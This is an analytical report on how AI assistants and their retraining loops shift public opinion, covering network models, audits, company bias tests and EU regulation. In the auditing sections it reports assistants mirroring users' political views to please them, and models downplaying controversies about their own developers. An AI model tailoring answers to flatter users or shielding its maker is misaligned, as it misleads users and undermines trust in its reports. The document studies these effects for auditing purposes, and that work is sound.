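To define "wrong", Acemoglu and colleagues suppose that people are estimating an unknown quantity, each starting with an independent, equally reliable estimate. The best available answer is then the simple average of those estimates, and the learning gap is the distance between the final consensus and that average. This standard suits factual questions, but on a question of values the gap only measures how unequally people's starting views count.

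### An example with two groups

Suppose a majority group is twice the size of a minority group, and people are five times as likely to have a link to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. The majority starts at 1 and the minority at 0, so the best answer is 0.667. Discussion without AI leads to a consensus of 0.759, because the majority receives more attention than its share of the population warrants. The learning gap is therefore 0.092.

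Now everyone gives the AI a weight of 0.1. The table shows the consensus for three choices of training data.

| Share of training weight on the majority | Fast retraining (ρ = 0.1) | Slow retraining (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.677 | 0.554 |
| 0.667 (proportional to size) | 0.738 | 0.706 |
| 0.9 | 0.791 | 0.839 |

The AI improves the consensus at both retraining speeds when its data are proportional, and slow retraining improves it more. When the data heavily favour the majority, the AI makes the consensus worse, and slow retraining worsens it more.

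Slow retraining preserves the AI's first position. If everyone has the same AI weight a, the share of the consensus that comes from the AI's first output is a/(a + 1 − ρ). With a = 0.1, this share is 10 per cent at ρ = 0.1 and 50 per cent at ρ = 0.9. Proportional data give a first output of exactly 0.667, which is worth preserving, but an output of 0.9 is not.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that AI always worsens learning when the majority's training weight exceeds a threshold, which is 0.8 for groups of these sizes. Above this threshold, the gap grows as the groups become more segregated. The result assumes that both groups rely on the AI equally.

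Favouring the minority has less predictable effects. In the table, a majority weight of 0.4 almost eliminates the gap under fast retraining but overshoots under slow retraining, leaving a larger gap than having no AI. The benefit also depends on how segregated the groups are. If people mixed freely, discussion alone would reach a consensus of 0.667, and the same AI with fast retraining would lower it to 0.640. If links within groups were 50 times as likely as links between them, discussion alone would reach 0.795, and the AI would lower it to 0.520. That is below the right answer, and slightly further from it than discussion alone would be.

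### Why fast retraining is fragile

A developer who knew exactly how segregated a population was and which people used the AI could choose training weights to suit that population. Since no developer knows this, Acemoglu and colleagues ask whether any single choice of weights improves learning across a range of populations. In their main theorem, they prove that a range of choices does so if ρ is above a threshold of at least 0.5, but that practically none does if ρ is below the threshold and retraining is fast.

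The two-group example helps explain why. If the data stay proportional but only the minority uses the AI, with a weight of 0.5, fast retraining leads to a consensus of 0.798. This is worse than without AI, because the minority hears majority views through the AI more often than it otherwise would. Slow retraining leads to 0.746, still slightly better than without AI. If only the majority uses the AI, the consensus is within 0.02 of the right answer at both speeds. Slow retraining therefore helps whether one group or both use the AI, while fast retraining makes the consensus worse when only the minority uses it.

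"Everywhere" is a demanding standard, though, because the theorem covers every combination of AI weights for the two groups, including those where one group listens to almost nothing but the AI. It also assumes that segregation could be extreme, with links within groups more than 40 times as likely as links between them for a two-to-one majority. Acemoglu and colleagues note that these limits simplify the proof and are not strictly necessary. Fast retraining can still improve learning in a particular population, as it does in two of the table's three rows. The theorem is a reason to distrust a design that nobody has tested across different populations.

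### One global system or several local ones

The same paper compares a single AI system with several specialised, or "local", ones. It models two groups and two topics, and each group has first-hand knowledge of a different topic. On each topic, the informed group starts at the right answer, 1, and the other group starts at 0. A local system learns only from the group that knows its topic, and that group also relies on it more than the other group does.

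If the same two groups have fast retraining, and people give a weight of 0.2 to the system for their own group's topic and 0.1 to the other system, the consensus is 0.837 on the majority's topic and 0.455 on the minority's. Without AI, it is 0.759 and 0.241. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that local systems always improve the consensus on both topics in this way.

A global system applies the same training weights to both topics. The starting beliefs on the two topics are exact opposites, so if the consensus on the majority's topic is 0.738, the consensus on the minority's topic must be 0.262. The two learning gaps therefore always add to 1. With local systems, the gaps add to less than 1 (0.71 here), so a global system must do worse on at least one topic.

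How much this counts against large assistants depends on what "global" means. The problem is using the same weights for people's opinions on every subject. An assistant that learned medicine mainly from doctors and farming mainly from farmers would behave like several local systems in this model, even if one company ran it.

### Putting the anchors back

Retraining has a different effect on people who stay partly attached to their innate opinions. The table uses the base case, with an AI weight of 0.05, an average innate opinion of 0.5 and symmetric influence. The assistant's opinion starts at 0.7 and either stays there or changes as the assistant retrains on the average opinion of the whole population, with ρ = 0.9.

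| Final average opinion | Assistant stays at 0.7 | Assistant retrains on the public |
|---|---|---|
| Stubbornness 0.3 | 0.521 | 0.500 |
| Stubbornness 0 | 0.700 | 0.567 |

With anchors, retraining eventually removes the assistant's original lean. The average opinion rises to 0.514 after five rounds, then falls to 0.504 after 20 and finally to 0.5. People keep returning to their innate opinions, but the assistant has no fixed opinion to return to. The speed of retraining affects how long this takes but not the final average. Without anchors, the assistant's first position permanently shifts the average, and slower retraining makes the shift larger.

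This reassuring result requires representative training data. If the data over-represent people on one side, each new version will lean that way again, and the average will not return to 0.5.

### When a platform predicts each user's opinion

*Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops* (Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner, 2026) adds retraining to the Friedkin–Johnsen model. In each period, a platform shows each user content that matches its prediction of that user's opinion. The user starts the period with a mixture of their innate opinion and the prediction, which has weight b. Users then influence one another by the usual Friedkin–Johnsen rule, with that mixture as their anchor. The platform observes each user's new opinion and uses it as its next prediction.

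The main theorem is that if the network is connected and everyone is partly stubborn, all opinions approach a single value as b approaches 1, even though the ordinary Friedkin–Johnsen model would leave people in disagreement. For smaller b, Wu and colleagues prove that if everyone has the same number of ties, the same stubbornness and the same b, raising b makes opinions less spread out without changing their average.

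This result differs from the earlier finding that an assistant which returns each user's own view slightly widens disagreement. That assistant took attention away from other people, whereas this platform takes weight away from the innate opinion. Each period's anchor already contains some of the compromise reached in the previous period, so the original differences fade.

In the earlier example with two camps, 46 per cent of the innate difference remained without an assistant. Under Wu and colleagues' rule, 44 per cent would remain at b = 0.1, 30 per cent at b = 0.5 and 8 per cent at b = 0.9. Full consensus therefore requires the platform to replace people's own starting views almost entirely. The persuasion experiments suggest much weaker influence, at least for a single conversation.

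The platform can also connect people who never talk. If it can't observe some users, it might show them the average opinion of those it can observe. Wu and colleagues prove that this can influence even a person who ignores everyone they know. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus* (2026) compares this to online shopping, where one person's laptop purchase changes what a stranger sees the next day.

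Simulations on parts of two real networks (1,789 Yelp reviewers and 2,163 users of the social network Pokec) extended the results to less accurate predictions. On the Yelp network with b = 1, differences of opinion almost disappeared under all four prediction methods. The starting opinions came from restaurant ratings and profile comments about smoking, but the researchers assumed the rest of the process, including how strongly predictions influence people.

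Personalisation may still preserve some variety compared with a shared system. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulates 100 writers who use AI and measures the variety of their language, not their opinions. Variety fell faster and further when a shared model kept retraining on their writing. Final variety was about three times as high when the model adapted only to each writer as when it adapted only to the whole group.

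### Counting the same evidence twice

A population can also lock in a false belief because people don't realise that the AI is repeating their own views back to them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models people who keep collecting new evidence about an unknown quantity. Each person tells the AI what they believe and how sure they are. The AI combines these reports, and each person treats its answer as independent evidence, although it includes their own earlier report. They become more confident, report this higher confidence to the AI, and count the same evidence again.

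Whether this feedback matters depends on the number of users multiplied by the AI's trust in each user and by each user's trust in the AI. If the product is below 1, beliefs converge to the truth. If it is above 1, confidence grows exponentially while genuine evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so new evidence can no longer correct an early mistake. With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 if both levels of trust are above 0.1.

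An AI that learns from more people may give each of them less weight, so even an assistant with millions of users may not meet the condition. Qiu and colleagues note that trust tends to shrink as groups grow. If each user's weight were one divided by the number of users, the product would exceed 1 only if people trusted the AI more than themselves.

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, find a similar threshold for errors that spread between people and a retrained AI. Without any filtering of AI content, their equations imply that errors die out if

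(1 − δ)[(1 − μ)A + μ] < 1

where δ is the share of errors that people catch or forget in each period, μ is the share of their information that comes from AI, and A is how much sharing multiplies errors. If δ = 0.1 and μ = 0.2, errors grow only when A is above about 1.14. Ordinary averaging has A = 1, so the danger comes from the assumption that social networks amplify errors. Retraining speed does not appear in the condition.

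Both models leave out some ways in which people discover mistakes. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which an AI tracks the population's average. Being able to copy the AI made the population better off overall only if people could override it and learn for themselves when a copied answer failed. People can do this more easily with a recipe than with a view on monetary policy.

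### Evidence from simulations and chat logs

Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, they consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that could read all their opinions. On each of the four topics, opinions became much more alike and ended near 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

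Equal averaging would have left that group near 0.5, so something else pushed it to one side, perhaps the authority's way of summarising opinions or a lean that all the copies shared. The researchers also told the simulated people how much to trust the authority. The simulations illustrate how lock-in could happen but are weak evidence that it happens to people.

The analysis of real conversations is more relevant. It uses WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through a third-party website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured how varied they were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If retraining narrows people's ideas, that variety should start to fall faster, or grow more slowly, when a new version of ChatGPT replaces an old one.

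On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes in the data. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. A further test followed the most active 1 per cent of users and controlled for differences between them. All six versions of this test gave estimates of lower variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one was not (p = 0.07).

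Even a clear drop would not show that retraining on users' opinions caused it. A new version may be better at some tasks or answer in a different style, and either could change what people ask. Users could also ask about fewer political topics without agreeing more about them. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early-stage and suggest that AI companies run randomised experiments. The results justify such experiments but can't be used to estimate the loop's strength.

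### How closely real assistants follow the public

The version names in WildChat include release dates, and successive versions from 2023 and early 2024 are roughly three to eight months apart. The persuasion experiments suggested that one round of the model lasts about a month. If a new version came out every five months and fully adopted the public's average opinion at that time, ρ would be about 0.8 per round. ρ would be higher if each new version also kept much of the older training data.

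Developers have a reason to keep those data. *Technohybridism* (2026) cites research on model collapse, in which models trained on AI-generated text lose the rarer parts of human writing. Developers can avoid this by adding AI-generated text to the human data instead of replacing the human data with it. Each new batch is then a smaller share of the total, so the assistant also responds more slowly to changes in public opinion.

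An assistant's position depends on post-training as well as what the public writes. In this stage, which follows the main training, developers adjust a model's answers with examples and ratings. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reports that studies most consistently identify post-training as the main reason models' answers are less varied than their training data. Training on ratings also moves answers towards what the raters believe, according to *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026). Raters are a small group, and developers choose them. Written instructions can also matter. For example, a single guideline from X accounted for most of Grok's lean in explaining posts about abortion.

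These choices can stop retraining from removing a lean. Suppose post-training makes every version 0.2 more favourable than the public is at the time. In the base case, the average opinion then settles at 0.523, slightly above the 0.521 reached with a fixed assistant. Without anchors, it would drift to the top of the scale, as it did with Out and colleagues' single media source. No available study measures how much of a real assistant's position comes from recent public opinion and how much from its developer, so it is unclear which of these cases is closest to reality.

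Live web search creates a faster loop that needs no retraining. An assistant that reads today's articles and posts before answering can respond to public opinion within hours, so ρ is close to zero for that part of its answer. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) studies a comparable loop among language models, whose accumulated recommendations shape later choices without any change to the models. With web search, the search engine's ranking replaces the training weights in determining how much influence each person has, so people who publish a lot and rank highly have the most. A post edited by an AI tool can influence an assistant's answers later the same day.

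## Which intervention points matter most

An assistant's effect on average opinion depends on its position, how much attention people give it, and how firmly they hold their starting views. Developers, regulators and users can each try to change some of these. The model predicts the effect of a given change but not its difficulty, which varies more than the effect does.

### What a 10 per cent change achieves

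Under the same simplifying assumptions as before, the assistant shifts the average opinion by

AI share × (ν − s̄), where AI share = (1 − λ)a / (λ + (1 − λ)a)

The assistant's lean, ν − s̄, is its position minus the average innate opinion. The shift is proportional to the lean, so cutting the lean by 10 per cent, from 0.2 to 0.18 in the base case, cuts the shift by 10 per cent.

Cutting the AI weight by 10 per cent, from 0.05 to 0.045, lowers the AI share from 10.4 per cent (0.035/0.335) to 9.5 per cent (0.0315/0.3315). The shift falls by 9.1 per cent rather than the full 10 because some of the random walks that no longer go straight to the assistant reach it later through other people.

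Raising stubbornness by 10 per cent, from 0.3 to 0.33, lowers the AI share to 0.0335/0.3635, or 9.2 per cent. The shift falls by 11.8 per cent because more walks stop at somebody's anchor and fewer reach the assistant.

For very small changes, a 1 per cent cut in the AI weight lowers the shift by (1 − AI share) per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in stubbornness lowers it by (1 − AI share)/(1 − λ) per cent. The second figure is above 1 only when the AI share is smaller than λ, so the shift is most sensitive to stubbornness of the three as long as the assistant's influence is fairly small. The table shows the same calculation for the low and high estimates from the persuasion experiments.

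| Case | AI share | Lean cut by 10% | AI weight cut by 10% | Stubbornness raised by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimate | 0.2% | −10% | −10% | −13% |
| Base case | 10.4% | −10% | −9.1% | −11.8% |
| High estimate | 24% | −10% | −7.8% | −10.2% |
| High estimate, stubbornness 0.1 | 49% | −10% | −5.4% | −5.4% |

The same percentage change can be harder to make in one parameter than in another. In a country of 100 million people, a developer could cut the base-case shift by a tenth by reducing the lean from 0.2 to 0.18, perhaps by editing one set of instructions. Reducing the AI weight by 11 per cent would have the same effect. But if each conversation has a pull of 0.10, the base case requires 35 million people to discuss the question with an assistant every month, and nearly 4 million of them would have to stop. A third option is to raise stubbornness by 8.4 per cent across the whole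 population, but nobody has shown how to do that.

### Changing the position

Developers can alter an assistant's position for every user with one change to its training, the filters on its answers, or its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before each conversation).

There is good evidence that this works, including the effect of X's guideline on Grok's explanations. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic rewrote Claude's system prompt, telling it to avoid unsolicited political opinions and use neutral terms. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* reports that GPT-5 models showed 30 per cent less bias than their predecessors.

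Balance also seems to reduce approval only slightly. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) treats an answer as neutral if people on both sides approve of it about equally, and describes a large study in which Americans rated AI answers. Answers written for both sides lost less than 10 per cent of the approval that one-sided answers got from their own side. The default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, while Grok's got less approval than was possible. Even the balanced answers rarely got an average approval score above 0.70 from either side, so an answer can be neutral in this sense and still leave people unsatisfied.

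This intervention has a weakness, because the people who can remove a political lean can also add one. Timoneda (2026, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*) points out that a developer can change an assistant's political behaviour without notice, and that nobody outside the company currently checks its political content. OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules for how their models should behave, but companies disclose only part of how they apply such rules. Outsiders can test an assistant against the published rules, but the rules alone don't show whether it follows them.

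### Changing the AI weight

Users can directly reduce the weight they give an assistant by using it less or discounting what it tells them. Platforms and regulators can encourage this with labels and warnings, and developers can show sources so that users check an answer before accepting it. Warnings have so far worked better for conversations than for autocomplete.

Developers can also make the assistant decline to take a position on a question. This brings the AI weight on that question close to zero unless the user asks another assistant, but it also removes whatever was useful in the answer.

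The table above may understate the effect of this intervention. If use grows quickly, the AI weight could rise by far more than a developer could offset by reducing a moderate lean.

### Making people harder to move

Media literacy courses and advance warnings about manipulation aim to make people hold on to their views under pressure. In the model, this raises their stubbornness, which weakens the assistant's influence on them, but also everyone else's. Raising stubbornness from 0.3 to 0.33 reduces the effect that a person who has found a good argument has on total opinion by about 9 per cent. The same increase also preserves more disagreement. In the earlier example with two camps and a fixed assistant, the camps keep 48 per cent of their innate difference instead of 45 per cent.

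Persuasion experiments cannot distinguish greater stubbornness from a lower AI weight, because they measure only the pull, (1 − λ)a. Suppose a warning reduces the pull of a conversation by 10 per cent. If people give the assistant less weight, the base-case shift falls by 9 per cent and conversations between people go on as before. If the warning makes them more stubborn in general, λ rises to 0.37 and the shift falls by 25 per cent, but 53 per cent of the difference between the camps remains. Researchers could tell the two apart by testing whether the warning also makes people less responsive to an argument from another person.

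The best courses would probably teach people to tell good arguments from bad ones. The Friedkin–Johnsen model can't represent this skill, because its only measure of a person's resistance is the same for good and bad arguments.

### Well-connected people and the links between them

When everyone uses the assistant equally and has about the same influence, there is no reason to target particular people. If a random tenth of the population stops using the assistant, the shift falls by 9 per cent.

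This changes when influence is very uneven. In the earlier example where one person in ten writes all the posts, persuading the posters to stop using the assistant would remove about 70 per cent of the shift. But campaigners would need to identify the posters and offer them a reason to give up a useful tool. A newsroom or political party could more easily set a rule for its own staff.

Changing who talks to whom achieves even less. When use is uniform, the AI share is the same in every network, so rearranging a platform's feeds does not reduce the assistant's influence on anyone. In the earlier example with uneven use, separating users from non-users barely lowered the average share.

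Cutting links could also do harm that the Friedkin–Johnsen model would not predict. In *Manipulating Collective Opinion through Social Network Intervention*, Hata, Lambiotte and colleagues (2025) study a model in which people with similar opinions make each other more extreme. They started with a population split into two camps, temporarily removed links or weakened interaction, and then restored the original network. Most people ended up on the same side and stayed there. The platform could cause this without any information about its users, but it could not choose which side won. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, restoring the links would restore the old equilibrium. The result comes from a simulation whose population has no innate opinions to return to, but it is a reason to be careful about cutting links, especially when the benefit is so small.

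### Reducing mirroring

A developer can also reduce the mirroring rate, r, so that users with different views get more similar answers. This makes people disagree less, but it exposes them to more of the assistant's lean.

With the other parameters at their base-case values, cutting the mirroring parameter r by 10 per cent, from 0.8 to 0.72, raises the shift in average opinion by 39 per cent and narrows the gap between the two camps by less than half a per cent. A developer who removed mirroring altogether would also have to reduce the lean from 0.2 to about 0.044 to keep the shift at its original size.

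It therefore makes sense to reduce the lean before reducing mirroring, or at least to do both together.

### More than one assistant

Competition between assistants helps when their leans differ. If people divide their attention equally among n assistants, only the average of the leans affects the shift. Suppose the leans vary around zero, are typically equal in size, and have a correlation of c between any two providers. The typical size of the average lean, measured by its standard deviation, is then

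size of one provider's lean × √((1 + (n − 1)c)/n)

With four providers and independent leans (c = 0), the square root is 0.5, so competition halves the typical lean. With c = 0.8, it is √0.85, or 0.92, so competition reduces the typical lean by only 8 per cent, and even an unlimited number of providers would reduce it by less than 11 per cent. Unequal market shares also weaken the effect. If one of four independent providers has 70 per cent of the market and the others have 10 per cent each, the reduction is 28 per cent instead of 50 per cent.

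The true correlation is unknown, but the AI editing experiments found similar biases across model families, and *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* found that four of the five assistants leaned the same way. Competition probably does little to reduce the leans that models share.

Having several providers helps more when a lean belongs to one company. If one of four equal providers gives its assistant a lean of 0.2 and the others have none, the average opinion rises by 0.005, compared with 0.021 if all four had it. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports a lean of this kind in some models, which play down controversies about the companies that made them. Only fairly large statistical tests can detect it. The paper advises journalists and researchers working on political topics to use systems from more than one company, or none. It also notes that Claude's published constitution asks the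 model to be even-handed about politics but also to avoid harming Anthropic's reputation.

Competition has a cost as well, because it lets people choose assistants that already agree with them, which has the same effect as mirroring.

### How to audit an assistant

To predict an assistant's influence, an auditor needs to know both its position ν and its mirroring rate r, and a single neutral question cannot reveal both. For example, an assistant with ν = 0.7 and r = 0.8 answers at 0.54 if it assumes that the person asking is at 0.5, so it seems almost neutral. If it assumes they are at 0.3, it answers at 0.38 and seems to lean the other way.

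Testing the assistant with two matched users solves this problem. The users follow the same script but hold different views, say 0.2 and 0.8, and this assistant answers them at 0.30 and 0.78. The mirroring rate is the difference between the answers divided by the difference between the users' views, or 0.48/0.6 = 0.8. The assistant's own position is (0.30 − 0.8 × 0.2)/(1 − 0.8) = 0.7. Adding users with other views shows whether the assistant mirrors everyone equally.

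Assistants make assumptions about who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models standard political questionnaires and varied only how the person asking described themselves. With no description, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 70–77 per cent of 500 strongly partisan questions. When the person claimed to be a conservative Republican, this fell to 14–43 per cent. When they claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to 85–93 per cent.

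The models may move less to the left than to the right because they already treat the person asking as left-leaning. When asked which answer an undescribed person wanted to hear, they chose the Democratic one 75 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for a progressive and 19 per cent for a conservative. Mirroring all users at the same rate could therefore produce much of this asymmetry, and the left-leaning scores in ordinary audits are partly a response to the auditor's presumed politics.

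This can happen even when users don't state their politics. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on ten political topics and found that the models' stances also shifted with the user's choice of terms and with politically loaded assumptions in the question.

Auditors should also test whole conversations, because people argue back. Timoneda cites research in which several turns of argument produced two to three times as much sycophancy as a direct question.

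Timoneda's own audit of 7,500 conversations with systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek is the closest to what the model requires. Each simulated user revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked about a topic, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models from different developers scored the answers, and Timoneda checked the scores against human coding.

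On abortion, GPT mirrored every user's views, while Grok mirrored only those of conservatives. Google's open model Gemma refused to take a position with any user. Claude took a position with 35 per cent of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else. All six systems mirrored users' views on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so those that held back on abortion were capable of mirroring. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six kept the same position with every user.

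Refusals matter because an assistant that answers only some users has a different AI weight for each group. For example, on an opinion scale from 0 to 1, an assistant with a neutral position of 0.5 might answer users at 0.8 but refuse users at 0.2. If both groups mostly talk to people who agree with them, the average opinion falls because only the first group is drawn toward 0.5. An audit that discarded refusals would miss this effect because every answer it examined would be neutral.

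Auditors need to repeat their tests with each new version of a model. Timoneda found that Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives.

### What the companies' own tests measure

Anthropic's test of political even-handedness gives a model pairs of requests from opposing perspectives and checks whether it answers both with similar depth and quality. In November 2025, as Fortune reported, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports 98.3 per cent without a system prompt, up from 94.9 for Mythos 5. The test now covers 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent, so the higher score did not come from refusing more requests.

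These scores can detect unequal treatment, but they are a poor measure of mirroring. An assistant that wrote an equally good case for whatever each user believed could get full marks for even-handedness. Anthropic separately measures how often answers acknowledge opposing views, which would detect some mirroring. The requests are also single messages, and the answers are graded by a Claude model, where an outside grader would be more convincing.

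OpenAI tested its models with questions of varying slant and found that they stay close to objective when the wording is neutral or slightly slanted, but show moderate bias when it is emotionally charged. It also estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, however, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a hundred were political, up to 1 per cent of those could be biased. A small lean repeated across many answers might also go unnoticed in any single one, but the Friedkin–Johnsen model predicts that it would still add up.

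### What European law covers

In the European Union, the AI Act regulates AI models and systems, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and search engines.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The European Commission could start enforcing them in August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce systemic risks. Stricter rules for "high-risk" systems will cover AI intended to influence elections. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amendment in July 2026 postponed these rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems. Most of the Act's transparency duties have applied since August 2026.

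The DSA now covers ChatGPT at least partly. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated it a very large online search engine. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) describes this as a first for an AI chatbot. From January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce risks to civic discourse and elections, commission independent audits, and give approved researchers access to data. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports that fines can reach 6 per cent of global revenue and that Grok is already under investigation.

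In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that a consistent political lean is legal. The AI Act requires developers to document their models but does not clearly require them to test for a lean. The Act's systemic-risk rules focus on illegal, false or discriminatory content, and a slanted text need not be any of these. The high-risk rules depend on a system's intended use, and nobody sells a writing tool as a way to influence elections. Tsirtsis and colleagues also doubt that the EU would enforce the rules firmly, or that a court would treat a lean as a systemic risk under the DSA without evidence that it changes opinions or votes. They describe the AI Act as not yet in force, which is out of date but does not affect the rest of their argument.

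Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, read the DSA more broadly, though not in reply to that paper. OpenAI must assess risks from the design of its service and related systems, and they argue that this includes how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources. The DSA lists harm to civic discourse separately from illegal content, so a lean would not have to be false or illegal to count as a risk. However, the designation is based on ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU. Many conversations involve no search, and it is unclear whether the law treats ordinary chat as a related system.

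A similar reply is possible for the AI Act, because the code of practice that helps developers comply with it lists "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk. EPD's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) quotes a definition that refers to the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". A lean that a company deliberately added and hid might qualify, but one that arose accidentally in training probably would not. According to CADE's *GPAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, companies that signed the code were still discussing how to identify manipulation scenarios. Anthropic's test for this risk measures whether a model without safeguards could run an influence campaign, which is a different problem from an ordinary assistant's lean.

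The claim of a legal gap therefore looks largely right for the AI Act and less certain for the DSA. Much depends on whether researchers can show that a lean affects opinion. The data access that begins in January 2027 may help them do this, at least for search.

### Which influence is legitimate

Aiming for zero influence would be a mistake. People often ask an assistant questions to learn something, and learning can change their opinions. Timoneda cites an experiment in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, an effect few people would want a developer to prevent.

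The definition of lean used so far has the same problem, because it measures distance from the average opinion. Suppose the public puts the chance that a vaccine works at 0.5, while the evidence supports 0.9. An assistant at 0.9 has a lean of 0.4 but raises the average to 0.542, closer to the evidence, while an assistant at 0.5 has no lean and leaves the average at 0.5. On factual questions, the right target is the best available evidence, and the harmful part of the lean is the assistant's distance from it.

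The strongest argument for working on the AI's position first is that changing it can remove a harmful shift in opinion and keep a useful one. Raising stubbornness by 10 per cent cuts the useful shift towards 0.9 by the same 12 per cent as a harmful one, and lowering the AI weight across the board also reduces both.

Questions of value have no agreed answer for an assistant to aim for. Equal approval from both sides is one possible standard, but people can approve of an answer because it leaves out facts they dislike. DeliberationBench instead compared the assistants' influence with how opinions changed after balanced public deliberation, which is harder to measure and depends on who organises the deliberation. A more modest, procedural standard is that users should be able to find out that an assistant has a lean, see the reasons and sources behind its answers, and get a fair account of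 the other side. An assistant could meet this standard and still shift the average opinion.

### A ranking, and what would reverse it

For a widely used assistant with a moderate lean and a developer willing to correct it, the evidence supports roughly the following order.

| Lever | Who controls it | Evidence that it can move | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Developers | Good | A developer can also use it to add a lean |
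| Mirroring, together with position | Developers | Fair, since assistants and versions differ | Can enlarge the shift in the average |
| AI weight | Users, platforms, developers, regulators | Mixed for warnings | Also weakens useful information |
| Competition | Regulators, buyers, users | Untested for opinion | Does little if leans are alike |
| AI use by well-connected people | Those people and their employers | Untested | Needs knowledge of who influences whom |
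| Stubbornness | Schools, public bodies | Not measured separately | Blocks good arguments and prolongs disagreement |
| Links between people | Platforms | Easy to change | Leaves the AI share the same when use is uniform |

Stubbornness ranks low despite having the largest effect per cent in the base case, because nobody knows how to raise it selectively.

This ranking changes if the developer is the source of the problem. A company that wants its assistant to lean will not remove the lean voluntarily, so outside audits, competition and a lower AI weight become more important. A lower AI weight also matters more when people cannot agree on the right position, because it does not require them to.

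If mirroring is close to 1, correcting the assistant's position achieves little, because the assistant hardly affects the average opinion. Reducing mirroring is then the priority for anyone mainly worried about division. Well-connected people become the most important intervention point if a small group produces most of what others read and uses AI for much of it. This description fits editing tools better than chatbots.

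The best intervention point may also change over time. *Targeting Behavior or Intention?* (Kamińska, Jędrzejewski and Sznajd-Weron, 2026) uses a model in which people can express one opinion and privately hold another. In that model, influencing what people express spread a new behaviour more effectively while few had adopted it, but influencing their private views worked better once adoption was high. The Friedkin–Johnsen model gives each person only one opinion, so it cannot show whether editing tools, which change what people appear to think, matter more at one stage of a debate and private conversations with an assistant matter more at another.

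If the low estimate is right, the assistant moves the average opinion by 0.04 points on a 100-point scale, which would not justify a costly intervention. Regular audits would still be worth paying for, because they are cheap and the assistant's lean and number of users can both change quickly.
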